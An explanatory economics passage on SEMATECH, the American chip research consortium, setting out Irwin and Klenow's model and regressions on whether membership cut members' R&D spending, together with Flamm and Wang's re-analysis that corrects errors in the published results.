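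A hypothetical consortium has 14 equal members, each with sales of $500 million and a research budget of $50 million, or 10% of sales. Each pays dues of 1% of sales, or $5 million. The dues total $70 million, and with full government matching the consortium spends $140 million. If θ is 0.1, each member receives knowledge that would have cost it $14 million to produce on its own.

Before joining, the member had expanded its research until another dollar would no longer pay. Its dues are fixed, so they don't change the cost of doing more research in its own laboratory. If the consortium does the same kind of research as the member, joining doesn't change what extra knowledge is worth to the firm either. The member therefore still wants effective R&D of $50 million. It gets $14 million of that from the consortium, so it cuts its own research to $36 million. Including the $5 million of dues,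 its total research spending is $41 million, $9 million less than before.

In general, when fourteen members each pay 1% of sales, their dues total 14% of one member's sales, and matching funds double this to 28%. Each member then cuts its own research by 28θ% of its sales. Since it also pays 1% of sales in dues, its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

| θ | Fall in own research (% of sales) | Dues (% of sales) | Change in total research spending (% of sales) |
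|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 0.036 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 1 | −1.8 |
| 0.20 | 5.6 | 1 | −4.6 |
| 0.36 | 10 | 1 | −9 |

The last row is the limiting case, in which members stop doing their own research. They spent about 10% of sales on research before SEMATECH, so this would have happened at a θ of 0.36. In fact, members still did most of their research themselves, so Irwin and Klenow conclude that θ must have been well below 0.36. Their estimates of the fall in spending correspond to a θ of about 0.1 or slightly less.

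SEMATECH could have spent its money well even if θ is low, because many firms use the same research. If a dollar of consortium research replaces only ten cents of research at each of 14 firms, it replaces $1.40 altogether.

How much a member can save also depends on what it would have done without the consortium. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, point out that firms can license results to each other after the research is finished. If a firm would have bought a licence anyway, it would not have repeated the research, so a consortium has less duplication to remove.

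SEMATECH's members differed widely in size, and their dues ranged from $1 million to $15 million. In the model, a budget of $200 million saves each member θ × $200 million of its own research spending, whatever its dues. A large firm that pays the maximum therefore comes out ahead if θ is above 0.075, a firm that pays $5 million if θ is above 0.025, and one that pays the minimum if θ is above 0.005. Small firms apparently had the best bargain, so it is puzzling under this model that their executives were the ones who complained about the cost.

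Consortium research was probably less useful to small chipmakers. They may have done little research of the kind SEMATECH did, which would have left them little spending to save by joining. Irwin and Klenow suggest that larger firms may have had a higher θ because they had more influence over the programme, and that the firms that left had a low θ. They acknowledge that their explanation depends on such differences, because if θ had been the same for every firm, all but the smallest American chipmakers should have wanted to join.

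### What the two hypotheses allow

The sharing hypothesis applies this model to SEMATECH, and it works only if the consortium sets a minimum for dues. With full matching, an extra dollar of dues gives the firm that pays it 2θ dollars' worth of research, which is 20 cents if θ is 0.1 and 72 cents at the limit of 0.36. A dollar spent in the firm's own laboratory gives a full dollar's worth, so each firm would choose to free-ride. But if all 14 firms pay a dollar, each gets $2.80 worth of research when θ is 0.1, so the minimum leaves them all better off.

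Under the commitment hypothesis, no member would have done the consortium's research alone, so members have no duplicate research to cut in their own laboratories. Their total research spending therefore rises by the full amount of their dues, or 1% of sales. For all members together, the increase is at most about $100 million a year, the half of SEMATECH's budget that the firms paid.

Irwin and Klenow regard the subsidy and the holdback rule as crucial to SEMATECH's existence under this hypothesis. Suppose the programme is worth 10 to each firm, and one firm's departure would barely affect it. Each member must pay 8, or 4 if the government covers half. A holdback rule delays results for outsiders until they are worth only 5. With both the subsidy and the rule, a member gains 6 by staying and 5 by leaving, so it stays. It would leave if either were removed, because without the subsidy it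 would gain only 2 by staying, and without the rule it would gain 10 by leaving.

When both hypotheses hold in part, the change in total research spending can range from a fall of (28θ − 1)% of sales to a rise of 1%. With θ at 0.1, the range is −1.8% to +1%. If half of the consortium's budget then pays for research that replaces members' own, and half for research they would never have done, own research falls by 1.4% of sales and dues add 1%, so total spending falls by 0.4% of sales. At the same θ, total spending falls whenever more than about 36% of the budget goes to research that replaces members' own. A measured fall is thus consistent with a consortium that spends more than half its money on new, high-spillover research.

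The hypotheses also differ about profits and productivity. If sharing is all that happens, members' profits immediately rise by the amount their spending falls. Their productivity doesn't change, because they know as much as before. If commitment is all that happens, the dues reduce profits at first. Profits and productivity rise only when the research produces useful results, which Irwin and Klenow expect to take at least a year.

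### Repeating an experiment or trying another

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin, like Irwin and Klenow, treat research as a single quantity, but a firm also decides which projects to try. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) models two firms that choose among many possible approaches to an innovation, only one of which will work.

A joint venture can reduce total research spending while either raising or lowering the chance of finding an innovation. In a simplified example, ten approaches are equally likely to be the right one, and each costs 1 to test. If two rivals both test the same four, they spend 8 in total and have a 40% chance of success. A joint venture that tests five approaches once each spends 5 and has a 50% chance, while one that tests only three spends 3 and has a 30% chance.

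Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture's effect on innovation depends on how closely the firms compete and how easily they can fund research. If the firms take few customers from each other, a joint venture raises the chance of innovation. If they compete more closely, each has a strong reason to be the only one with the new technology, and a joint venture removes that reason. It can then raise the chance of innovation only if the firms are short of funds and borrowing is expensive, because the money they save on duplicate projects pays for approaches they would not otherwise have tried. These results hold even without spillovers.

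SEMATECH's members competed closely in some products and hardly at all in others, so the model gives no single prediction for them. Some members told GAO that higher dues would have to come out of their other research, which suggests that their budgets were tight and that they could have used any savings. Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture can be profitable for firms even when it makes innovation less likely, because it cuts their costs. A firm's willingness to join is therefore weak evidence that the public benefits.

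Duplication and variety are also hard to tell apart early in a line of research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that nobody can rank the approaches well at that stage, so it is important to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. A consortium that cuts rival projects early because they look alike saves money, but the risk of losing knowledge is greatest then.

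### When shared research makes other research worthwhile

Irwin and Klenow predict that members will spend less on research, assuming that consortium research is a substitute for members' own. They recognise that the analysis is more complicated if consortium research is a complement, making members' own research more worthwhile. Flamm and Wang consider this assumption a serious weakness and give an example in which sharing raises spending without any spillovers.

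Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on a product of their own. Each preliminary project costs 4, and each company's own project costs 10, so a company working alone would spend 22. If its product would earn only 20, it would lose 2, so neither company starts. If they share the preliminary work, each spends 6 on it and 10 on its own project, for a total of 16, and makes a profit of 4. Both companies then go ahead, and their combined research spending rises from zero to 32.

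If each product earns 30 instead, both companies would go ahead alone and spend 44 between them. Sharing again brings the total to 32, which is now a fall of 12, and the companies learn nothing they would not have learned anyway. The consortium does the same work in both cases. Whether it raises or cuts spending depends on whether the later projects would have been worth doing without it.

An industry usually has projects of both kinds, so the overall change depends on how many were just short of being profitable. With complements, Irwin and Klenow's upper limit of 1% of sales also no longer applies. When each product earns 20, each company spends another 10 on its own research on top of the 6 it pays towards the shared work.

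Complementarity could also arise from absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use outside research. Some models that Brunner and colleagues review assume that this capacity grows with the firm's own research. A member that closed its process laboratory might then learn little from the reports and engineers that came back from Austin. In Irwin and Klenow's equation, θ would fall as a member's own research fell, which would give members a reason to cut less.

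*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint research and their own research at the same time, as SEMATECH's members did. It finds that sharing information with partners contributes to both kinds of research, and that the two reinforce each other.

SEMATECH's research could have either cut or raised its members' own research spending. A chipmaker that no longer had to test a machine because SEMATECH had tested it could save the money. A chipmaker that got a more precise machine might spend more to develop a new chip design that the machine had made feasible. Flamm and Wang saw no empirical evidence that SEMATECH's research was a perfect substitute for its members' own, and thought their example was about as plausible a description as any. The sharing hypothesis is therefore a possible account of SEMATECH, but it does not follow from the fact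 that members shared results.

### New firms

Irwin and Klenow's calculation ends when members have cut their spending. Flamm and Wang also consider the new firms that enter afterward. Members now earn the same revenue at a lower cost, and their higher profits attract new firms that do their own research. Firms keep entering until revenue only just covers the cost of production and research.

In the example with 14 equal members and a θ of 0.1, the members' research spending falls by $126 million, from $700 million to $574 million. A new firm that joins and spends $41 million like the others makes up nearly a third of that drop. The firms' combined effective R&D could even rise, since the original members know as much as before and the newcomers add their own efforts. But Flamm and Wang expect new firms to offset only part of the drop in spending. New firms also take sales from existing ones,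 and in Flamm and Wang's model, industry research as a share of sales declines as the number of firms grows.

This argument about entry is sound in principle, but it probably mattered little for SEMATECH in its early years, when charging new members back dues helped keep newcomers out of the consortium. New chipmakers outside it did not get the members' savings, although they could later buy the improved machines. Entry is more likely to matter over a decade or two, or in a consortium that is cheap to join.

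### Whether spending can settle the case for a subsidy

Irwin and Klenow's equation supports their view that the sharing hypothesis does not justify public funding. Without a subsidy, 14 equal members gain from a consortium if θ is above 1/14, or about 0.071. Above the same threshold, their combined savings on research exceed the consortium's cost. A subsidy that fully matches members' contributions lowers the members' threshold to 0.036. If sharing is the consortium's only effect, the subsidy therefore turns a loss into a gain for members only when θ is between 0.036 and 0.071, where the consortium costs more than it saves.

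Flamm and Wang reply that a subsidy can be justified even without spillovers. They rely on Arrow, who considered an inventor with complete legal control over an invention that lowers production costs. The inventor charges competing manufacturers a royalty on every unit they make.

Suppose a product costs $70 to make and sells for $70. Buyers want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, so they buy 30. An invention lowers the production cost to $20. The inventor earns the most by charging a royalty of $40 per unit, which brings the price down to $60 and raises sales to 40 units. The royalties come to $1,600. Buyers also gain $350 from the lower price, which the inventor cannot collect. If the research costs $1,800, the inventor would lose $200 and so won't do the research, even though its total benefit would be $1,950.

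The gap arises because the inventor must charge all buyers the same price. Katz and Ordover likewise argue that even airtight property rights don't let an innovator capture the full value of its results to others. In Arrow's model, the problem affects only inventions that cut costs enough to lower the product's price. For smaller cost reductions, the inventor sets a royalty equal to the whole saving, so the price doesn't change and the inventor collects all the benefit. Even then, society would gain more if manufacturers could use the invention free of charge.

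Firms can also do too much research. Flamm and Wang note that companies racing for the same patent may together spend more than the invention is worth, and they conclude that the case for a subsidy depends on the industry.

Arrow showed that firms may do too little research even without spillovers. This weakens Irwin and Klenow's claim but doesn't by itself justify the money that went to SEMATECH. In Irwin and Klenow's equation, matching funds for a consortium don't correct the shortfall, because members respond to a larger subsidy by cutting their own research further, which leaves their effective R&D unchanged. Public money would add to knowledge only if the consortium did research that members would not otherwise have done, made members' later projects worthwhile or drew new firms into the industry.

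Each of these can happen while members' total spending falls, because members may save more on duplicated work than they spend on new projects. A rise in spending is no better a test, since members might only be spending more on a research race that was already excessive.

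## The Irwin and Klenow study: comparing members with non-members

In theory, SEMATECH could have raised its members' total research spending by up to 1% of sales, or cut it by considerably more. To find the actual effect, Irwin and Klenow used company accounts to compare members' R&D intensity with that of American chip firms outside the consortium. They also polled the 14 members, but only five replied.

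### The firms and the raw averages

Irwin and Klenow took the firms' accounts from Compustat, a database of company financial reports. They included American firms that reported their research spending and whose main business was semiconductors and related devices. The sample had 71 firms and 689 firm-years (one firm's figures for one year) from 1970 to 1993.

Only six of the 14 founding members were among the 71: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight, including IBM, AT&T and Motorola, had their main business elsewhere, so the study provides no evidence on how they responded. LSI Logic and Micron count as members only through 1991 because they left early the next year. The estimate of SEMATECH's effect comes from 32 firm-years of membership, with six for each of the four firms that stayed and four for each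 of the two that left.

| Average R&D intensity | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 |
| Members' lead (points) | 3.1 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

Members' R&D intensity, the share of sales they spent on research, rose, but non-members' rose much faster. Relative to non-members, members' R&D intensity fell by 3.0 percentage points, or by 4.8 points if research is measured against assets instead of sales. Given these averages, Irwin and Klenow found it hard to imagine that SEMATECH had raised its members' R&D intensity.

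However, the averages don't follow the same firms over time. The sample has about 20 non-members in a typical year before 1988 and about 38 afterwards. Suppose the first 20 kept their R&D intensity at 7.4% throughout, and 18 newcomers arrived with an average of 15.6%. The non-members' average would rise to 11.3%, as it did, without any firm changing its R&D intensity. Irwin and Klenow suspected that something like this had happened, with new firms in the mid-1980s doing more research for their size than the firms they replaced.

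### The regression

To separate SEMATECH's effect from the changing mix of firms, Irwin and Klenow used a regression, which estimates how far one quantity varies with each of several others. Their equation was:

R&D intensity = a × membership + b × last year's R&D intensity + firm effect + year effect + age effect + error

Membership is 1 if the firm belonged to SEMATECH that year and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient a is therefore the gap, in percentage points, between members' R&D intensity and the level the rest of the equation predicts for them.

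The firm effect is a separate constant for each firm. It captures whatever kept that firm's R&D intensity permanently high or low, such as the kind of chip it made. The regression in effect compares each firm with itself over time, so the arrival of research-heavy newcomers no longer looks like a rise in non-members' spending.

The year effect captures changes common to all firms, such as the slump of 1985, when falling sales pushed R&D intensity up. Suppose a member's R&D intensity rises from 11% to 12%, while a typical non-member's rises from 8% to 10.4%. The regression uses the non-member's rise of 2.4 percentage points as the estimate of how much the member's R&D intensity would have risen without membership, so the estimated effect of membership is −1.4 percentage points.

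The equation includes last year's R&D intensity because firms find it costly to change their research budgets quickly. Its coefficient, b, is 0.43 in the first version of the results, so if a firm's R&D intensity was one point higher last year, its intensity would tend to be 0.43 points higher this year, other things being equal. As a result, a measures only the effect in a member's first year. If a is −1.30 and b is 0.43, membership lowers R&D intensity by 1.30 points in the first year, 1.86 in the second and 2.20 in the fourth, and the reduction levels off at 2.28. Flamm and Wang point out in their National Academies study that Irwin and Klenow considered only the immediate effect.

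The age effect has three levels, for firms up to two years old, three to five years old, and six or older. Irwin and Klenow included it because research takes time to produce sales, which should give young firms a high R&D intensity. But in the first version, the constant is 7.0 for the youngest firms and 10.5 for the oldest, so a given firm's R&D intensity tended to rise as it aged. The choice of age groups seems to matter little for SEMATECH's estimated effect, because the findings held up when Irwin and Klenow measured age differently.

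Irwin and Klenow ran the regression over two periods, each with and without weights. The weighted estimates give more influence to firms with more assets, while the unweighted ones treat all firms equally. The last column below shows the 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that are reasonably compatible with the data if the equation is right.

| Period | Estimate | Effect of membership (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
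|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–93 | unweighted | −1.30 | 0.49 | −2.3 to −0.3 |
| 1970–93 | weighted | −1.02 | 0.33 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| 1980–93 | unweighted | −1.83 | 0.60 | −3.0 to −0.7 |
| 1980–93 | weighted | −1.84 | 0.49 | −2.8 to −0.9 |

All four estimates are negative, and none of the intervals includes zero. They are much smaller than the raw gap of 3.0 points, so the changing mix of firms seems to account for a good part of that gap. When Irwin and Klenow measured research against assets, the effects were similar, between −1.04 and −1.53. All of these numbers are uncertain, however, because Flamm and Wang later found that the published table had swapped the results for sales and assets and overstated one coefficient a hundredfold, and they could not reproduce most of the standard errors.

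Irwin and Klenow also tried dating the start of SEMATECH to 1987 or 1989, leaving out Intel, and using an earlier edition of Compustat with a slightly different set of firms. The findings held under all of these changes. Leaving out Intel is the most useful check because, with only six members in the sample, one unusual firm could have produced the whole result.

### From percentage points to $300 million

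To express the effect in dollars, Irwin and Klenow applied a fall of 1.4 percentage points, the average of their eight published coefficients, to 1991. The firms in the sample had sales of $31.1 billion that year and spent $3.2 billion on research. SEMATECH members accounted for $20.7 billion of the sales and $2.2 billion of the research spending, which was 10.6% of their sales. Adding back 1.4 points gives 12.0%, or about $2.5 billion, as what members would have spent without SEMATECH. The difference is $300 million, or $290 million before rounding, which is about 12% of what members would otherwise have spent and, by Irwin and Klenow's figures, 9% of the whole sample's research spending.

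The abstract presents the $300 million as the amount by which SEMATECH's members cut their spending, but the calculation covers only the six members in the sample. Spending at the other eight, including IBM and Motorola, could have risen or fallen. The figure is also imprecise, since the confidence intervals in the table correspond to cuts of about $70 million to $620 million. 1991 was the members' fourth year, for which the first version of the equation implies a fall of 2.2 points, or roughly $450 million.

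Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the calculation assumes SEMATECH had no overall effect on chip sales or on other firms. This is a strong assumption, since the consortium existed to make its members more competitive. Suppose a firm spends $12 on research for every $100 of sales. If its sales rise to $113 and it still spends $12, its R&D intensity falls from 12% to 10.6%, which is as large as the whole estimated effect. The results for assets are a partial check, because the value of a firm's assets doesn't move with each year's sales, but a firm that sells more will usually build more factories too.

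### How useful the research would have to be

In Irwin and Klenow's model, a member's total research spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales, where θ is the usefulness parameter. A fall of 1.4% implies a θ of about 0.086. This means that each dollar SEMATECH spent let each member spend 8.6 cents less on its own research, or $1.20 less across all 14 members. A member cut its own research by 2.4% of sales and paid 1% in dues, so its total fell by 1.4%. The four coefficients in the table give values of θ between 0.072 and 0.101.

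These values seem modest and plausible, but they depend on the model's simplification that all members are the same size and pay the full 1% of sales. The six firms in the sample had average sales of $3.45 billion in 1991. If fourteen firms of that size had each paid 1% and the government had matched it in full, SEMATECH's budget would have been $966 million. Its actual budget that year was $233 million, partly because no firm had to pay more than $15 million.

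With the actual budget, consortium research has to be far more useful to produce the same fall in members' spending. A cut of $290 million across six firms is about $48 million each. Each firm also paid between $1 million and $15 million in dues, so the average firm must have cut its own research by $49 million to $63 million. For a budget of $233 million to replace that much research at each firm, θ would have to be between 0.21 and 0.27, about three times the figure from the equal-members model.

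The estimated fall at six firms is larger than everything SEMATECH spent that year. This is possible because several firms can each save money from the same result, and research from earlier years may still have been producing savings. But about $130 million of the 1991 budget went to projects with equipment makers, and members had mostly not been doing that research themselves. Either sharing worked remarkably well or part of the measured fall had another cause, such as growth in members' sales.

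A higher θ would also make the results easier to reconcile with the commitment hypothesis. In the equal-members model, a θ of 0.2 produces a fall in research spending equal to 1.4% of sales even if only 43% of the budget replaces members' own research, so the other 57% could be research that no member would have done alone. Irwin and Klenow wrote in the abstract of their 1994 working paper that they tested the two hypotheses. In the published article, they acknowledged that they had not explicitly tested either, though they described the results as clearly more consistent with sharing.

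### Profits, investment and productivity

The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about profits and productivity as well as research spending. Irwin and Klenow ran similar regressions for profits, productivity and investment, on slightly different sets of 75 to 81 firms.

| Measure (%) | Members, before and from 1988 | Non-members, before and from 1988 | Effect of membership in the regressions (points) |
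|---|---|---|---|
| Return on sales | 23.7 → 30.6 | 15.6 → 18.6 | +5.4 to +6.7 |
| Return on assets | 28.3 → 28.1 | 17.6 → 19.0 | +2.0 to +4.7 |
| Investment as a share of sales | 17.1 → 15.6 | 10.0 → 7.3 | positive, not significant |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 9.6 → 13.1 | 9.2 → 8.9 | −0.4 to +5.8 |

Return here means sales minus the cost of labour and materials, as a percentage of sales or of assets. Irwin and Klenow consider the higher profits broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis, but the increase is much larger than the hypothesis predicts. Savings of 1.4% of sales on research should raise the return on sales by 1.4 points, and the estimated increases are about four to five times that.

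Something else must have been raising members' profits, and the year effects would remove it only if it helped all firms equally. Irwin and Klenow mention the cheaper dollar, the trade agreement with Japan and the shift from memory chips to microprocessors as reasons not to credit SEMATECH with the industry's revival. These changes may not have affected a large microprocessor maker and a small maker of specialised chips equally. If they raised members' sales more than other firms', they would also have lowered members' R&D intensity, and this drop would appear in the main regression as an effect of SEMATECH. Intel's success in microprocessors can't be the whole explanation, since the findings held without Intel.

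The timing of the profits doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses either. The sharing hypothesis implies a gain from 1988 and the commitment hypothesis implies one from 1989 or 1990, but the results barely changed when Irwin and Klenow moved the starting date anywhere between 1987 and 1990.

Irwin and Klenow looked at investment because SEMATECH had shifted its focus to equipment makers. More reliable machines are in effect cheaper, and members could get them before other firms, so Irwin and Klenow expected members to shift some of their spending towards equipment. The estimates were positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

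Productivity would have been a better test, because the sharing hypothesis predicts no change and the commitment hypothesis predicts faster growth. Irwin and Klenow measured it as sales per employee, adjusted for chip prices. In the raw averages, productivity growth sped up among members and slowed slightly among non-members, which fits the commitment hypothesis better. But sales per employee at a single chip firm are extremely volatile. The largest estimated effect, 5.8 points a year, has a standard error of 4.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +14. Irwin and Klenow call these results uninformative. The evidence favoring sharing over commitment is therefore almost entirely the fall in research spending.

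### Who joined, and what happened to everyone else

Firms chose whether to join SEMATECH, and their research plans may have influenced the choice. The firm effects control for permanent differences between firms, but not for changes already under way. Suppose a chipmaker had decided by 1987 to shrink an expensive process laboratory, and joined the consortium to keep up with the technology more cheaply. Its R&D intensity would fall after 1988 whether or not SEMATECH existed, but the estimated effect of membership would still include the fall.

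Economists often handle this problem with an instrument, something that influences whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its R&D intensity. Irwin and Klenow tried firm size, measured by assets. Larger firms had more to gain from shared research, and their dues rose less steeply than their sales. Before 1988, size and R&D intensity were uncorrelated, as a good instrument requires. But size did little to explain which firms joined, so the study has no effective correction for self-selection.

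The comparison also cannot show what SEMATECH did to non-members. Any effect on them becomes part of the year effects, and the regression measures only the difference between the two groups. If non-members learned enough from SEMATECH to cut their own research by one point, a gap of 1.4 points would mean members had cut theirs by 2.4. If non-members raised their research by 0.7 points to keep up with the consortium, the same gap would mean members had cut theirs by only 0.7, and the industry as a whole might have saved very little.

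Non-members' R&D intensity could also have risen because they lost business. The economist Linda Cohen argued in 1994 that a consortium that includes only part of an industry imposes costs on the firms outside it. Suppose a non-member spends $11 on research per $100 of sales, then loses a tenth of its sales to SEMATECH's members. If its research spending stays the same, its R&D intensity rises from 11% to 12.2%. In the regression, this looks just like a cut in research by the members, even though no firm has spent less on research.

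### The case against the subsidy

Irwin and Klenow had found that chipmakers learn from each other's production, even across national borders. But they asked whether federal money for SEMATECH led to more research, and returned to this question in *Sematech: Purpose and Performance* (1996), a short article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They argued there that the case for public funding is weaker if members cut their research spending by more than the subsidy.

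By Irwin and Klenow's estimates, members spent $300 million less on research each year than they would have without the consortium, and the government contributed about $100 million. Members could have paid the government's share themselves and still spent $200 million less. They would therefore have had good reason to fund SEMATECH without the subsidy, which would have paid for research that would have happened anyway. The equal-members model leads to the same conclusion, but by a smaller margin. With θ at 0.086 and no subsidy, members would pay dues of 1% of sales, which would replace research of their own worth 1.2% of sales.

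This argument applies to the members as a group. A single firm can gain even more by letting the others pay, and in 1992 most members indicated to GAO that they would not pay more to make up for even a small cut in federal money. The argument also applies better to an established consortium than to a new one. In 1987 nobody knew whether rival chipmakers could work together, and federal money reduced how much each firm would lose if they couldn't.

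Benefits to firms outside the consortium might still justify a subsidy. William Spencer, SEMATECH's chief executive, and Peter Grindley made this case in 1993, arguing that all American companies could buy the equipment SEMATECH helped develop. Irwin and Klenow accept the principle, but note that equipment makers could sell to foreign firms too, so some of the benefit went abroad. Irwin and Klenow can't measure these benefits with their data, because they can't separate SEMATECH's effects on non-members from the year effects.

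*No Thanks For Sharing*, an article on the working paper in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted Klenow as saying that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it". The published study doesn't go nearly that far. It describes its results as a small step towards estimating SEMATECH's return to society. That estimate would require much more detailed evidence on the gains and losses of chip buyers and of firms inside and outside the consortium.

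In the follow-up article, Irwin and Klenow name a tax credit for research as the alternative. Its main advantage is making each additional research project cheaper for the firm. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 9 to a chipmaker. A 20% tax credit cuts the firm's cost to 8, so it goes ahead. Matching funds for SEMATECH leave the cost of the firm's own project at 10, so it still turns the project down. A credit is also open to firms of every size, including those that couldn't spare the money for dues or the engineers to send to Austin, and it lets firms choose their own projects.

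A tax credit is much less effective at encouraging research with large spillovers. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 7 to each of 14 firms. No firm will do it alone, even if a credit cuts the cost to 8, although the project is worth 98 to them together. A consortium could fund it for about 0.7 per firm. A tax credit also doesn't remove duplication. If two firms each spent 10 on the same experiment, both would claim the credit, and taxpayers would contribute 4 towards research that only needed doing once.

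A tax credit could also cost taxpayers much more. A 20% credit on all the research of the six members in the sample would have cost about $440 million in 1991, more than four times the federal contribution to SEMATECH, and most of it would have gone to research the firms were already doing. Governments can limit the cost by giving the credit only for increases in spending, but a firm that saved money by sharing research would then earn a smaller credit than one that kept duplicating its rivals' work.

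## The re-analysis by Flamm and Wang: how firm is the finding?

Irwin and Klenow's case against the subsidy depends on their estimate that members cut total research spending by 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million in 1991. Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, of the University of Texas at Austin, checked that estimate for the National Academies in 2003. They obtained some of the original data and computer code, reran the regressions, then tried other samples and methods. Their results still suggest some fall in spending, mainly at the larger members, but don't provide a reliable figure for it.

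### Errors in the published table

Flamm and Wang found that the headings in Irwin and Klenow's main regression table were swapped, so the results printed for research as a share of sales were really those for research as a share of assets, and vice versa. Averages published elsewhere in Irwin and Klenow's article support this. They imply that research came to about 9.2% of sales and 9.8% of assets over the whole sample, but the regression table gives these two figures the other way round.

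One coefficient was also wrong. The article gives an unweighted effect of −1.04 percentage points for 1970–93, but Flamm and Wang got −0.01 when they ran the same regression on the same data. The weighted effect stayed at −1.53. The table below shows how both corrections change the results for R&D intensity. Flamm and Wang report new runs only for 1970–93, so for 1980–93 the table gives the printed figures under the correct headings.

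| Effect of membership (points of sales) | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–93, unweighted | −1.30 | −0.01 |
| 1970–93, weighted | −1.02 | −1.53 |
| 1980–93, unweighted | −1.83 | −1.51 |
| 1980–93, weighted | −1.84 | −1.20 |

The $300 million estimate came from averaging all eight printed coefficients, although half of them measured research relative to assets rather than sales. The four corrected results for sales average −1.06 points, which would lower the figure for 1991 to about $220 million. Individually, they imply anything from almost nothing to about $320 million.

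The corrected coefficient is one hundredth of the printed one, and the same factor separates a fraction from a percentage, so Flamm and Wang could conceivably have made a mistake of their own. Their other unweighted results make this less likely. On three narrower selections of the same firms, they got −0.68, −0.21 and +0.07, all closer to zero than −1.04.

Smaller discrepancies also reduce confidence in the published numbers. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce most of the standard errors, and they got 8.0 instead of the printed 5.0 for one of the constants for firms' ages. They had more trouble with the study's results on other subjects. For example, the article gives the same average investment, to two digits, for the 822 observations from the whole period as for the 558 from its later part. They thought this highly implausible.

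### Why the weights matter

The corrected results for 1970–93 depend on how firms are weighted. With equal weights, SEMATECH made no difference to its members' R&D intensity. With firms weighted by assets, it lowered their R&D intensity by 1.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.5 to −0.5.

Both results could be right if large and small members behaved differently. Suppose a member with assets of $9 billion cuts its R&D intensity by 2 points, and one with assets of $1 billion raises its own by 2 points. The unweighted average change is zero, but the average weighted by assets is −1.6 points because the larger firm counts nine times as much.

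This would fit Irwin and Klenow's suggestion that consortium research was more useful to large firms. If so, the weighted estimate better reflects the members' total savings, while the unweighted estimate better reflects how joining affected a typical member.

But the weights could also have produced the result by accident. With only six members in the sample, the weighted estimate depends mainly on the largest, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. If their sales grew quickly for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH, that alone could explain the result. Irwin and Klenow's findings held without Intel, which is somewhat reassuring, but excluding Intel gives the remaining large members even more weight. The weights also change the comparison group, because the spending level expected of members then depends mostly on large non-members.

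### Which firms were comparable

Irwin and Klenow used Compustat's industry codes to identify chipmakers. Flamm and Wang looked at what each of the 71 firms did and sorted them by type. They call a firm a broad producer if it makes a wide range of integrated circuits (chips that combine many components), and a narrow producer if it makes a few specialised ones.

| Type of firm | Firms | SEMATECH members |
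|---|---|---|
| Broad producers | 11 | 6 |
| Narrow producers | 27 | 0 |
| Fabless firms, which design chips but don't make them | 10 | 0 |
| Makers of single components, such as transistors | 11 | 0 |
| Suppliers of materials | 2 | 0 |
| Makers of other electronic components | 5 | 0 |
| Others | 5 | 0 |

Almost a third of the sample made no integrated circuits, and another ten firms had no factories in which to use SEMATECH's methods. The sample includes Applied Solar Energy and the Japanese manufacturer Kyocera, although Irwin and Klenow described their firms as American. Only five of the 65 non-members were broad producers like the members.

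The mismatch could distort the comparison. Suppose designing specialised chips became more expensive in the late 1980s, so narrow producers raised their R&D intensity by 2 points while broad producers did not change theirs. Members would appear to have cut their R&D intensity by up to 2 points, even though they had made no cut. Firm effects would not remove this error because they capture only permanent differences between firms.

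Flamm and Wang therefore repeated the regression with only the broad producers, the most comparable firms. The estimated effect was −0.21 points without weights and −1.35 with them. The weighted estimate is close to the original, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +0.8. There are too few of these firms to show whether SEMATECH cut members' research a great deal or not at all.

Adding the 27 narrow producers made the weighted estimate much more precise, at −1.52 with an interval of −2.6 to −0.5. Flamm and Wang judged whether the addition was fair with a Wald test, which checks whether two groups' coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. Narrow producers passed, as did fabless firms in the weighted regressions. Makers of single components and suppliers of materials and equipment did not, so Flamm and Wang left them out. Passing is weak evidence of similarity because,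 with so few broad producers, the test could miss large differences.

### The bias from last year's spending

Irwin and Klenow's equation includes both last year's R&D intensity and a firm effect, which in practice comes from the firm's average over all its years. Using both causes a bias.

Suppose a firm's R&D intensity is 10% in one year, 13% in the next because of a one-off accident, and then 10% again. Its average is 11%, so the three years differ from the average by −1, +2 and −1 percentage points. The regression treats this swing from below to above average and back as a tendency for R&D intensity to reverse itself, although the firm has no such tendency. It therefore underestimates b, the carry-over from one year to the next.

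The bias shrinks as the number of years per firm grows. Irwin and Klenow's data cover 24 years, but the average firm appears in fewer than ten of them. In a simple model of this kind with ten years of data, a true carry-over of 0.5 would typically be estimated at about 0.34.

An error in b also affects the estimate for SEMATECH, because the regression divides a member's lower spending between its membership and its lower spending the year before. The long-run effect is even more sensitive to b. It equals the first-year effect divided by 1 − b, so a first-year effect of −1.5 points grows to −2.3 if b is 0.34, and to −5 if b is 0.7.

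Flamm and Wang dealt with the bias by analysing changes from one year to the next, a method called differencing. A firm effect of 4 points adds 4 to both years, so subtracting one year from the other removes it. But last year's accident then affects both the change being explained and the earlier change used to explain it. Flamm and Wang therefore needed instruments, variables that help predict the earlier change but are unrelated to the accidents. They used the firm's R&D intensity two years before and its assets in the current year and the two preceding years.

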